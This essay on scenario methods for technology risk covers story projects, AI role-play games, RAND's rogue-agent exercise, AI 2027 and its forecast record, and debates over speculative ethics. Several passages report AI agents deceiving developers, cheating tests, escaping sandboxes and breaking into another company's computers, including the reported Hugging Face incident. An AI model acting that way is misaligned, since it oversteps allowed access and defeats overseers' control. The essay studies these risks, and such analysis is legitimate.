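The Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University brings together 15 to 30 people for each project. *Seven science fictional affordances for technology assessment* (Eschrich, Finn and Wylie, 2026) describes how small teams of writers, artists and experts plan a future together and then produce stories, pictures and essays about it. NASA and the US Department of Energy have been among the funders.

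*Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology by Finn, who founded the centre, describes the procedure in more detail. A team starts from a premise, such as a city like Phoenix running entirely on renewable energy in 2050, and spends a day or two working out a timeline, important people and places, and points of friction. Finn wants writers to answer practical questions that inventors can ignore, such as who owns a device, who pays for it and who repairs it.

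In one story, Detroit has built scaffolding for a solar roof over the city, and neighbourhood associations control the space above each house. A sick woman faces eviction because she has used the space above her house to shelter migrating birds. An engineer estimating the roof's electricity output would have no reason to ask who could evict a resident. The story raises that question, though it can't establish that a real city would behave this way.

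Finn also reports the most direct evidence that any of these story methods revealed something new to an expert. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, who wrote an essay in response to a story by Paolo Bacigalupi, said the story had "revealed an important connection in robotics law" that had never occurred to him. This is one expert's report about one story, and the connection was a point of law rather than a threat to humanity. Eschrich and his co-authors say that they did not set out to assess whether their method works. They also acknowledge that their contributors tend to be richer than average and to come from universities and other prestigious institutions, which limits the range of experiences the stories draw on.

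### Role-play games about AI

In a role-play game, unlike a story by a single writer, each player has a reason to spoil the others' plans. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe the games that became Intelligence Rising. By then they had held more than 30 events, each with 3 to 70 people. Participants play presidents, company heads and other leaders. In each turn, which covers a year or two, they negotiate, choose public and secret actions, and hear from the facilitator how the world has changed. Afterwards the facilitator reveals what was secret, and the players discuss what surprised them.

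In a later version, eight players run the American and Chinese governments and the companies Alphabet and Tencent. They use AI researchers to develop technologies that unlock more advanced ones, and roll dice to see whether the research succeeds. The limited supply of researchers makes players compete.

The designers suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10 per cent chance of happening. Suppose eight players each take one action in each of six turns. If each action has a 10 per cent chance of being an unlikely one, the chance that all 48 are ordinary is about 0.6 per cent. Nearly every game will therefore leave the most probable path, which is useful for exploring, but nobody should read an ending as a forecast. In one game, unemployment in 2035 was 17.1 per cent, China was preparing a small city on Mars, and confidence in the safety of a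 new general AI ranged from 25 to 75 per cent.

Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong in which people who acted out a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than people who tried to put themselves in someone else's position. This supports role-play as a way to predict how known parties will behave in a known dispute, but it does not show that players find new dangers. The topics in the games, such as espionage, unemployment, surveillance and autonomous weapons, were already familiar to researchers. In the early games, the outcome also depended heavily on what the facilitator believed about AI.

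RAND has run shorter exercises for officials. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour scenario called Robot Insurgency, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts. Participants played members of the committee that advises the president on national security. In the first turn, a briefing told them that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world. Notetakers recorded the questions that decisions depended on, and the abilities and plans that participants wished they had.

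The designers supplied the rogue agents, so the exercise is no evidence that such an attack is likely. The participants found a problem with the response. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to mobilise against China, but if AI agents had, they wanted China's rapid help to contain them. A government could hardly do both at once, and a wrong guess could turn a software accident into a confrontation between nuclear powers. In 1960, Schelling had described the same kind of danger with false radar warnings. The exercise added the practical conclusion that officials need a fast way to establish who or what is behind an AI attack.

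### Science fiction science

Players in a game know they are playing and may not act as people would in reality. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes studying the future with controlled experiments instead. Researchers simulate a technology that does not exist yet, randomly assign people to different versions of it, and measure what they think and do. The aim is to escape a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980: a technology is easiest to steer when it is new, which is also when people know least about its effects.

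Their main example is their own research on driverless cars. They asked people whom such a car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and eventually collected more than 40 million decisions from around the world. People wanted driverless cars to save as many lives as possible, but preferred to buy one that would protect its passengers. A philosopher could have guessed that these preferences might conflict, but the researchers measured the conflict before anyone could buy such a car.

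Other researchers have had hidden human operators play machines that nobody could yet build. In one study, people took instructions from a robot boss whose decisions an experimenter controlled, and the results suggested that people might obey a machine in authority when they should not. Experiments on cooperation found that people were less likely to cooperate with a well-meaning machine than with another person, because they thought it acceptable to exploit the machine. These findings concern the social part of an imagined danger, which Wilkes thought storytellers could not fill in reliably.

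Rahwan and colleagues identify three threats to the method's validity:

1. People today may be bad at acting as future users would, because people often mispredict even their own feelings.
2. The simulated technology may differ from the real one. Surveys 20 years ago asked about nanotechnology that would improve people's minds, but nanotechnology did not develop that way.
3. Society may change in the meantime. The COVID-19 pandemic, for example, made people more willing to accept care robots.

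More realistic simulations help with the first threat but not with the other two. Rahwan and colleagues therefore recommend studying technologies that have at least a small working prototype, effects that appear quickly, and changes of moderate size. Human extinction and the slow loss of human influence fail all or most of these tests. The researchers advise their peers to study narrower uses of AI, such as automated medical triage, rather than avoid AI altogether.

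The method could still test one step in a longer sequence of events. Suppose a scenario depends on power engineers refusing to disconnect a malfunctioning AI system because a shutdown would black out a hospital. Researchers could put real engineers in a simulated control room, vary the harm a shutdown would cause, and count how many disconnect the system. If 90 per cent did so within five minutes, that step would look doubtful. The result would apply only to these engineers and this control room, and Rahwan and colleagues warn that exact figures can give policymakers a false sense of precision.

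### AI 2027 as a scenario

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is the best-known AI scenario with dates that people can check. Its main author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on forecasting at OpenAI and left partly because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. In 2021 he had written another scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, said in *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the date on the 2021 scenario might take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". That counts in Kokotajlo's favour, although people are also more likely to remember scenarios that prove accurate.

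The team wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, asking what would probably follow from the last. They drew on trends in computing power, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. By March 2027 its systems can do the work of the best programmers, and by the end of the year it has superintelligence. A Chinese rival steals one of its models in early 2027. When researchers find evidence that a later model is working against them, a committee has to decide whether to slow down.

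The scenario branches at that decision. In one ending, the company races on, and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down, builds a model that is easier to monitor and keeps control, though a small group ends up with enormous power. The second ending was not presented as a recommendation.

AI 2027's contribution was to put known dangers in sequence and tie them to particular decisions. In 1965, Good had described machines that design better machines, and researchers had worried for years about misalignment that tests fail to reveal. With the scenario laid out, a reader can ask who would sit on the committee that votes on whether to stop, whether it would see the evidence in time, and what would happen if it voted to stop and a competitor did not.

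Vice-President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read Kokotajlo's scenario. In September 2026 a Senate subcommittee invited Kokotajlo to a hearing subtitled "Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs, *Rogue AI*, 2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face by then, and *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) cites that attack. The hearing is good evidence that senators were willing to listen to him, but the attack may have mattered more than the scenario, and neither Vance's remark nor the hearing shows that the scenario changed a law.

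### The dispute over the timeline model

AI 2027 supported its dates with a mathematical model, which drew more criticism than the story did. The model relied on time horizons, which measure the length of tasks an AI can complete with a given reliability, based on how long they would take a skilled person. METR, which developed the measure, had found that time horizons were doubling every few months.

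In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a detailed criticism. In one version of the model, each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the time needed for n doublings is:

45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

Ten doublings take about 29 months and twenty take about 40, while an infinite number take only 45. Starting with an AI a thousand times worse adds ten doublings but delays the predicted arrival by only about ten months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the delay would be 45 months. The prediction therefore depended mostly on the assumption that progress speeds up, for which there was little evidence.

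Some of the forecasters were doubtful too. FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the forecast, expected AI to take about three times as long to match the best programmers as the other forecasters did. The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit research group led by Kokotajlo, later acknowledged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that a graph the authors had shared contained an error.

The authors have moved their dates both earlier and later. They now predict when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 for several reasons, including that newer models had continued the fast trend.

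By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had stopped relying on time horizons alone, because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave the most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. A simple version of the forecast starts with Kokotajlo's guesses that uplift was 2 at the time, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so an automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

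The result depends heavily on the first number. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, probably an underestimate, and a survey of Anthropic's staff that gave an average of 4. If the other guesses stay the same, starting at 1.2 gives May 2029 and starting at 4 gives September 2027. The three authors' overall forecasts, which use a fuller model and their own judgement, also differ.

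| Forecaster | 10 per cent chance by | 50 per cent chance by | 90 per cent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a government that slowed development would not prove them wrong. Lifland and colleagues admit they had not been clear about this before. The assumption makes the forecasts more useful to someone deciding whether to slow AI down, but harder to score if anyone does.

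### How AI 2027 has scored

The AI Futures Project grades AI 2027 by comparing the speed of real progress with the speed in the story. In February 2026 it estimated that progress in 2025 was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace on the quantities it could measure, and judged most of the other predictions to be on schedule. The table gives some individual results, including the project's later judgements on 2026.

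| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85 per cent on a standard programming test by mid-2025 | 74.5 per cent |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company in late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| A company valuation of $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October 2025 |
| The leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its American rivals in late 2025 | A lead of 0 to 2 months |
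| AI automates much coding in early 2026 | Happened largely as described |
| China combines its AI projects and gives priority to chips by mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| China's best models about 6 months behind in mid-2026 | About 4 months behind on one index |

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check, found that AI 2027's predictions for August 2025 came true in September. The scenario had come out only about four months before August, so a month's delay meant progress was roughly a fifth slower than predicted.

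In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the overall pace at 70 to 90 per cent, after dropping older predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores. The programming test was one of that year's worst results, with scores rising by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, so part of the apparent improvement may come from changing what was counted. The authors' largest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, and they wonder whether they chose a poor survey to measure it.

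Some predictions were also easy to get right. The AI Futures Project admits that its description of how companies train models was already true when it was published. In a stronger test, outsiders would choose the predictions and the scoring rules in advance.

Even so, AI 2027 has done well for such a detailed scenario. Its timeline was too fast, but many other forecasters erred more in the opposite direction. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI researchers also underestimated it, and mostly only company leaders overestimated it.

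Accurate forecasts of the speed of AI progress are little evidence for the warning in AI 2027. Revenue and test scores cannot show whether a future model will deceive its makers, whether a committee will ignore the evidence, or whether people will die. Those claims rest on separate arguments about misalignment. A reader who trusts them because the revenue figure was nearly right is making the mistake that Tetlock saw when experts imagined Canada's futures in detail. The committee's decision is still just as worth thinking about, even though China has not acted as the scenario described.

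### Scenarios in European regulation

None of these methods obliges anyone to reply. European regulators have come closer. The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from what such models can do. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security asks a company that signs to follow roughly these steps:

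1. Identify the systemic risks that its model might pose.
2. Write scenarios for each of them, in suitable number and detail.
3. Use the scenarios to model how harm could come about, and test the model.
4. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm is.
5. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, and report to the EU's AI Office.

The code names four risks that every signatory must consider: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of control over a model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies must also look for other risks. The scenarios come before the risk estimate, so under the code a vivid scenario cannot replace an estimate of probability.

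In a loss-of-control scenario, a company might describe an agent that cannot pass a test honestly, finds a flaw in its sandbox, breaks into another company's computers and goes unnoticed for weeks. Each step suggests something to measure, such as how often agents leave a sandbox and how long staff take to notice. In 2025 someone would have had to imagine this sequence, but after the attack on Hugging Face a company could copy most of it from the incident reports.

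The weakness is that companies write their own scenarios and have considerable freedom over how many to write and how detailed to make them. A company that wants to release a model quickly has a reason to imagine dangers it can already handle. The AI Office could counter this by comparing scenarios from different companies and asking each company why it left out scenarios that others included.

### The "day after" exercises

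In October 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately rehearsing what would follow a catastrophe involving AI. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within 6 to 12 months. The exercises focused largely on the public and political reaction. The companies wanted to educate members of Congress before a crisis to help shape the laws that followed. An OpenAI spokesperson said its scenarios "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

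In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) replied that cybersecurity writers have followed the same script for thirty years. They describe a catastrophe as inevitable, assume that the public will panic, and predict that only disaster will make Washington act. Journalists then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat, reasoning that serious people would not rehearse for something that was not coming. Lawson adds that such stories tend to favour a policy that benefits the storyteller. AI companies that sell defences against AI attacks and want to influence regulation fit that description.

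Lawson's best example is a 1996 RAND study, *The Day After … in Cyberspace II*, in which Iran launches devastating cyberattacks on the United States and its own neighbours. In the actual war with Iran thirty years later, he writes, cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. This is a good reason not to treat a rehearsal as a prediction, though one failed scenario cannot show that scenarios usually fail. Lawson also says that *The Day After*, the film that gave the method its name, helped to change Reagan's views on nuclear war, but Reagan's diary does not support this.

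A small calculation supports Lawson's main point. Suppose that a cautious company has a 90 per cent chance of holding such an exercise if a major attack is coming, and an 80 per cent chance if it isn't. Someone who thought an attack as likely as not should become only slightly more confident on hearing about the exercise:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) = 53 per cent

The executives may have better unpublished evidence, such as records of what their models did in tests. That evidence should count, but the rehearsal adds almost nothing to it. Real incidents are more informative. Curi mentions a hacker who allegedly used AI tools to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, which shows that one person can do serious damage, though far less than shutting down a country's water. The industry's prediction could become a testable forecast if somebody defined a "major event" now and checked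 in October 2027 whether one had happened.

### The case for preparing anyway

Lawson accepts that planning for an uncertain future is important. Official warnings have become more urgent. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports an open letter in which more than 100 companies said that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026) describes a report in which the House intelligence committee, borrowing a phrase from the 9/11 Commission, warned that a "failure of imagination" about AI could lead to a disaster comparable to 9/11.

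A government can find some precautions worthwhile without accepting these predictions. Suppose that manual controls for a country's water plants cost $100 million and would prevent a quarter of the $10 billion in damage that an attack would otherwise cause. The controls would save $2.5 billion in an attack, so they are worth buying if the chance of one during their lifetime is above 4 per cent. Officials who disagree about whether the chance is 10 or 40 per cent can still agree to buy them.

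Participants in RAND's exercises looked for measures that would help regardless of who was behind an attack. They suggested stronger defences for power, water and military communications, and plans to isolate data centres that might have been taken over. Those who discussed building shutdown switches into robots and other machines worried about the risks to security and civil rights, and nobody was sure that a switch would work on a machine an attacker already controlled.

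Organisers could also answer part of Lawson's objection by running an exercise twice with similar groups, once with an attack by AI agents and once with a severe storm that causes the same failures. If both groups found that nobody could run the water plants by hand, the government would have a reason, independent of the AI scenario, to train operators.

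## Whether a merely possible danger deserves attention

Many imagined dangers might be possible, but nobody can give even a rough probability for them. Philosophers have argued since the 2000s about how much attention such dangers deserve. The argument began with nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, which some enthusiasts expected to make people far cleverer or even immortal.

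### Nordmann's "if and then"

In *If and Then*, Alfred Nordmann (2007) criticised a pattern he saw on both sides of that debate. People start with a technology that might one day exist (the "if") and move on to a consequence that seems to need attention now (the "then"). Along the way they drop the "if", which makes a remote possibility look inevitable.

His clearest example is about ageing. One can reasonably say that if doctors could ever stop people ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. But it is unreasonable to call anyone who doubts the research today an accomplice to murder, because that claim needs evidence that the research is likely to succeed, and the first claim provides none.

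Extrapolation can also obscure the condition a prediction depends on. In 2002 paralysed patients could send a computer 2 bits of information a minute through a brain–machine interface, and about four years later they could send 40, or five letters. Notes from a workshop suggested that similar progress might bring them to the speed of speech by 2020. But if the rate had kept multiplying by 20 every four years, patients would have matched speech, at roughly 900 letters a minute, by 2013 and been about 200 times faster than speech by 2020.

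Nordmann also thought people confused physical possibility with technical possibility. A machine is physically possible if it breaks no law of nature, and technically possible if people can build it. He contrasted the enhancement debate with global warming, where the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it.

This matters, in his view, because ethical concern is scarce, and time spent on the rights of immortals is taken away from technology that is changing people's lives now. He also objected that people today have no sound standpoint from which to judge radically altered humans of the future. That is a serious problem for judging whether a posthuman society would be a triumph or a disaster, but much less of a problem for judging extinction, since people don't need a theory of human nature to object to everyone being killed.

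One of Nordmann's targets was Bostrom, who had written in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann compared this to creationists demanding equal treatment because biologists cannot offer absolute proof. The comparison is unfair, because Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility, and AI has since advanced enough to show that doing so in 2006 was worthwhile. Nordmann was equally dismissive of molecular factories that would bring worldwide abundance, and there his scepticism was justified, since nobody has built one.

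### The replies of Roache and Grunwald

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the focus on speculation distracts from the real issue. If ethicists discussed only what was already happening, scientists would have no ethical guidance on where to take their research next. She agreed that attention is limited, but thought people should direct it wherever it protects or creates the most value, whether the problem is current or imagined. If an outcome is bad enough, ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports preparing for it even when it is very unlikely.

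Suppose an ethicist can study either a device that is harming 1,000 patients today or a future one with a 1 per cent chance of harming 10 million. The expected number of victims is 1,000 in the first case and 100,000 in the second, so Roache's approach favours the second unless the ethicist can do much more good in the first. Nordmann could fairly ask where the 1 per cent came from. If someone made it up, the ethicist is treating a possibility as a forecast, which is what Nordmann objected to.

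Armin Grunwald, who also works on the ethics of technology, took a position between the two. He accepts that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies, as long as people work out how much anyone knows about the future in question. He calls such speculation explorative philosophy, which clarifies what a vision of the future means and what it assumes about people. He distinguishes it from applied ethics, which is supposed to guide decisions. On this view, a philosopher could usefully ask how immortality would affect marriage, but should not advise a health ministry based on the answer.

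Later defenders of anticipation also tried to limit it. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, distinguishes four ways of using imagined futures, only one of which is prediction, and argues that Nordmann's criticism overlooks this variety. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* proposes staying within a "technological horizon", meaning the futures that people can understand reasonably well from today's AI and institutions. Its main example is discrimination by automated decision systems, where it credits researchers' early warnings and proposed remedies with reducing the harm. That is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

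The horizon works well for dangers like that one, but less well for existential risks, many of which lie near or beyond it. The essay leaves open whether truly transformative AI falls within it.

### Possible, impossible and not ruled out

Possibilistic reasoning is reasoning about what could happen when no defensible probability is available. A 50 per cent chance of heads rests on evidence if the coin has been flipped a hundred times, but a 50 per cent chance that one unknown football team will beat another only expresses ignorance. Giving a range of probabilities does not always help, because a range needs credible upper and lower limits, as Curry (2019) points out in a discussion of worst cases for the climate.

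The philosopher Gregor Betz worked out a more careful way to talk about such cases, with climate change as his main example. Scientists who report only the outcomes they have shown to be possible may leave out a real catastrophe, but if they report everything they cannot rule out, they will include a great deal of fantasy. Betz therefore separated outcomes shown to be possible, outcomes shown to be impossible, and outcomes merely not ruled out. On his account, showing that an outcome is possible requires showing that it is consistent with what is known about the world, not just describing it without contradiction.

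Three dangers from earlier in the history of imagined disasters fit these classes. The table's last column gives a response each class could justify.

| Class | Imagined danger | Why it belongs there | What it could justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown possible | A large asteroid hits the Earth | It has happened before | Telescopes, and a costly mission if one is on its way |
| Shown impossible | A nuclear bomb sets fire to the air | The air would lose energy faster than it produced it | Checking the calculation, then nothing |
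| Not ruled out | Mirror bacteria spread through the living world | Each step is plausible, but nobody has made one | Cheap experiments, and a narrow halt to building one |

A danger can change class, as a fire in the atmosphere did when physicists fully ruled it out, only in 1979. Research is most valuable for a danger that nobody has ruled out, because it may move the danger into another class. For example, biologists can expose immune cells to mirror proteins, and the expense is tiny compared with the harm that a mistaken ban, or a mistaken lack of one, might do.

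The classes also apply to the individual steps of a scenario. AI agents have already broken out of a test and into another company's computers, so that step is certainly possible. Nobody has shown whether AI could kill everyone. A company asked about extinction therefore doesn't answer the question by citing the break-in, though a critic who dismisses the whole scenario as fiction ignores a step that has already happened.

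A danger can also be possible without being likely. Asteroid impacts are the best established of the three dangers in the table, yet the chance of one causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years is tiny. Betz acknowledged that his classes make standard decision rules harder to apply. Under the rule "avoid the worst possible outcome", for example, the choice depends on whether outcomes that nobody has ruled out are included.

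### Opposite catastrophes

If the mere possibility of a disaster were enough to justify a costly policy, it would also justify the opposite policy. To keep a virus from causing the invented cereal famine, a government could ban the engineered bacterium. But it is just as easy to imagine a fungus that attacks all wheat not protected by the bacterium, in which case the ban would cause the famine.

Suppose a ban lowers the chance of the first famine by *a* and raises the chance of the second by *b*. If both famines would be equally bad, the ban reduces the danger only when *a* is greater than *b*, and it is worth having only when the difference justifies the ban's drawbacks. If the government knows only that both famines are conceivable, it can conclude at most that *a* and *b* are not zero, but it needs to know which is larger.

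The same difficulty affects proposals about AI. A permanent ban on advanced AI might prevent a takeover by machines, but it might also deprive people of the means to stop an engineered plague. Being able to imagine either outcome is not enough to decide whether to impose a ban.

Evidence can help the government choose between the two dangers. If plant scientists find that viruses of this kind exist and that the strains are nearly identical, while nobody can describe how the fungus would work, the first famine deserves more of the government's attention. The government can also look for a measure that helps with one danger without making the other worse. Requiring farmers to use several strains of the bacterium would limit the damage from a virus and keep some protection against a fungus. A temporary rule is easier to justify than a permanent one, since officials can drop it if the danger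 turns out to be impossible.

Strong action can be justified against a danger that nobody has fully demonstrated. Waiting for proof that mirror bacteria can overrun the living world would mean waiting until somebody had made them. The case for halting work on them rests on evidence for several of the steps that would lead to that outcome, the possibility that a release would be irreversible, and how little people would lose by not making this one kind of organism. A ban on all research into mirror-image molecules would need much better evidence, because it would deprive patients of new medicines.

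### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Nordmann's worry about scarce attention came up again when AI became news. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", and Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* that people should focus on the harm AI was already doing.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that tested one version of this claim. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. A control group saw no headlines. Every other participant saw five news headlines with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its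 benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the material shown to each group would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If people had a fixed amount of worry, their ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, should have fallen. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines on those ratings.

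| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Statistically clear after correcting for many tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
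| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

Only the fall of 0.42 points looks like distraction. It did not reappear in the third experiment, whose result makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. Participants in every group also thought AI was more able, and more likely, to cause immediate harms than existential ones. This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people stop caring about present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the finding as an example of a general tendency for one worry about AI to strengthen another. The positive numbers in the table fit that tendency, but most are too uncertain to establish it.

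The experiments provide much less evidence about money and laws. A participant can rate every danger 9 out of 10, but a ministry has to divide a limited budget among them. Five headlines in one day are also a poor substitute for years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

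To find out whether attention to extinction displaces attention to other AI problems, researchers would need to know what funders and legislators would otherwise have done. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to research on AI and extinction. Her gift displaces research on biased algorithms only if she would otherwise have funded that research. Comparing budgets before and after 2023 would not be enough, because ChatGPT had just made all kinds of AI research more fashionable. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about the claim that talk of extinction created the investment boom, since ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear.

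### Philip Ball and the rogue machine

In 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, thought both men were sincere but was dismayed that journalists hardly questioned them. Hubinger's number looked "plucked out of thin air" to Ball, yet nobody seemed curious about how he had reached it.

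Ball argued that extinction stories can distract from fraud, deepfakes and AI-generated sexual abuse images, and can even advertise AI by making it sound immensely powerful. He also objected to reports that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue" when they broke into Hugging Face. He cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned safeguards off and accidentally left a route to the internet. A story about a rogue machine makes it easy to forget the company's role in the break-in. In a later article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball said he was really objecting to this framing, not to the probabilities. He thinks the AI industry has set the terms of the debate and that too few people outside it know how to challenge them.

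Huw Price had already answered part of this in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial. He asked why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. As his title suggests, a big enough disaster deserves attention even if it is not very probable. Hubinger's 10 per cent may well be a guess, but rejecting it does not make the true figure zero, and someone who thinks the danger is negligible also needs reasons.

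Mitchell's point about OpenAI can also support the people Ball criticises, because careless companies are part of most realistic accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Ball says people could have switched the agents off at any time if they had been paying attention, but they were not, and a future system might do far more damage before anyone noticed. The company was responsible for the missing safeguards, and the agents' behaviour determined what happened without them. Both problems need fixing, so an inquiry should cover both.

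Ball's point about journalism is stronger. A reporter who hears "10 per cent" should ask which steps the figure covers, what evidence supports each one and what would change the speaker's mind. The answers would be a better test of Hubinger's claim than his job title. The same laws could often serve both camps. For example, a duty to report serious incidents would help both police who investigate AI fraud and researchers who worry about losing control of AI.

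### Whose imagination counts

If a small group chooses which futures to worry about, its tastes may determine which ones everyone else hears about. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that this has happened in the study of existential risk. They call the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs: that people should explore becoming posthuman, that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, and that the distant future matters overwhelmingly.

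Few people hold all three beliefs. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the second belief. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. The money also comes from a small group. Elon Musk gave $10 million to start the Future of Life Institute's work. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, which two billionaires founded, had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, including some that are not existential.

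These beliefs affect what counts as a disaster. By Bostrom's definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without much new technology could be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree. They also fear that anyone who thinks an astronomically large future is at stake may too easily justify dangerous emergency measures.

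Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular moral view may still be correct. Their criticism is stronger for some dangers than for others. The case for listing a stagnant but happy civilisation as a danger depends on the techno-utopian approach, but the case for listing an engineered plague does not, since a farmer who has never heard of posthumans has every reason to care about one. Cremer and Kemp suggest studying extinction separately from the question of which futures are best, and letting the public deliberate about policy. This would at least show which conclusions hold without the three beliefs. Nobody has tested whether a broader group would also notice more real dangers.

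Wealth and geography narrow the group further. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects that rich people in the global North have treated extinction as the most important risk while misinformation was already doing damage in countries such as Kenya. Vivid cases may narrow even experts' attention. One scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that wonderful stories make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this does not make it the greatest risk. This is close to the worry about good-story bias.

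In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and researcher Dejan Grba argues more harshly that science fiction, dubious scholarship and the AI industry's interests support one another. In his account, companies profit when people believe their products will soon be all-powerful, institutes with ties to industry study the resulting dangers, and the media spread the most sensational versions. He accepts that science fiction can provide metaphors for thought experiments, but not valid forecasts.

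Commercial interest is a good reason to check a claim, but not to reject it. Drug companies profit from saying their drugs work, and some of those drugs do work. AI companies can profit from playing dangers down as well as from exaggerating them, so their commercial interest does not show whether they are overstating or understating a danger.

Grba's argument against Bostrom is weaker. He says there is no reason to think that software with a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom's argument from instrumental convergence requires only that the machine seek control as a means to its goal. Grba is more convincing when he complains that writers on AI safety often treat all human interests as compatible. A machine that faithfully served one government or company could still be a disaster for everyone else.

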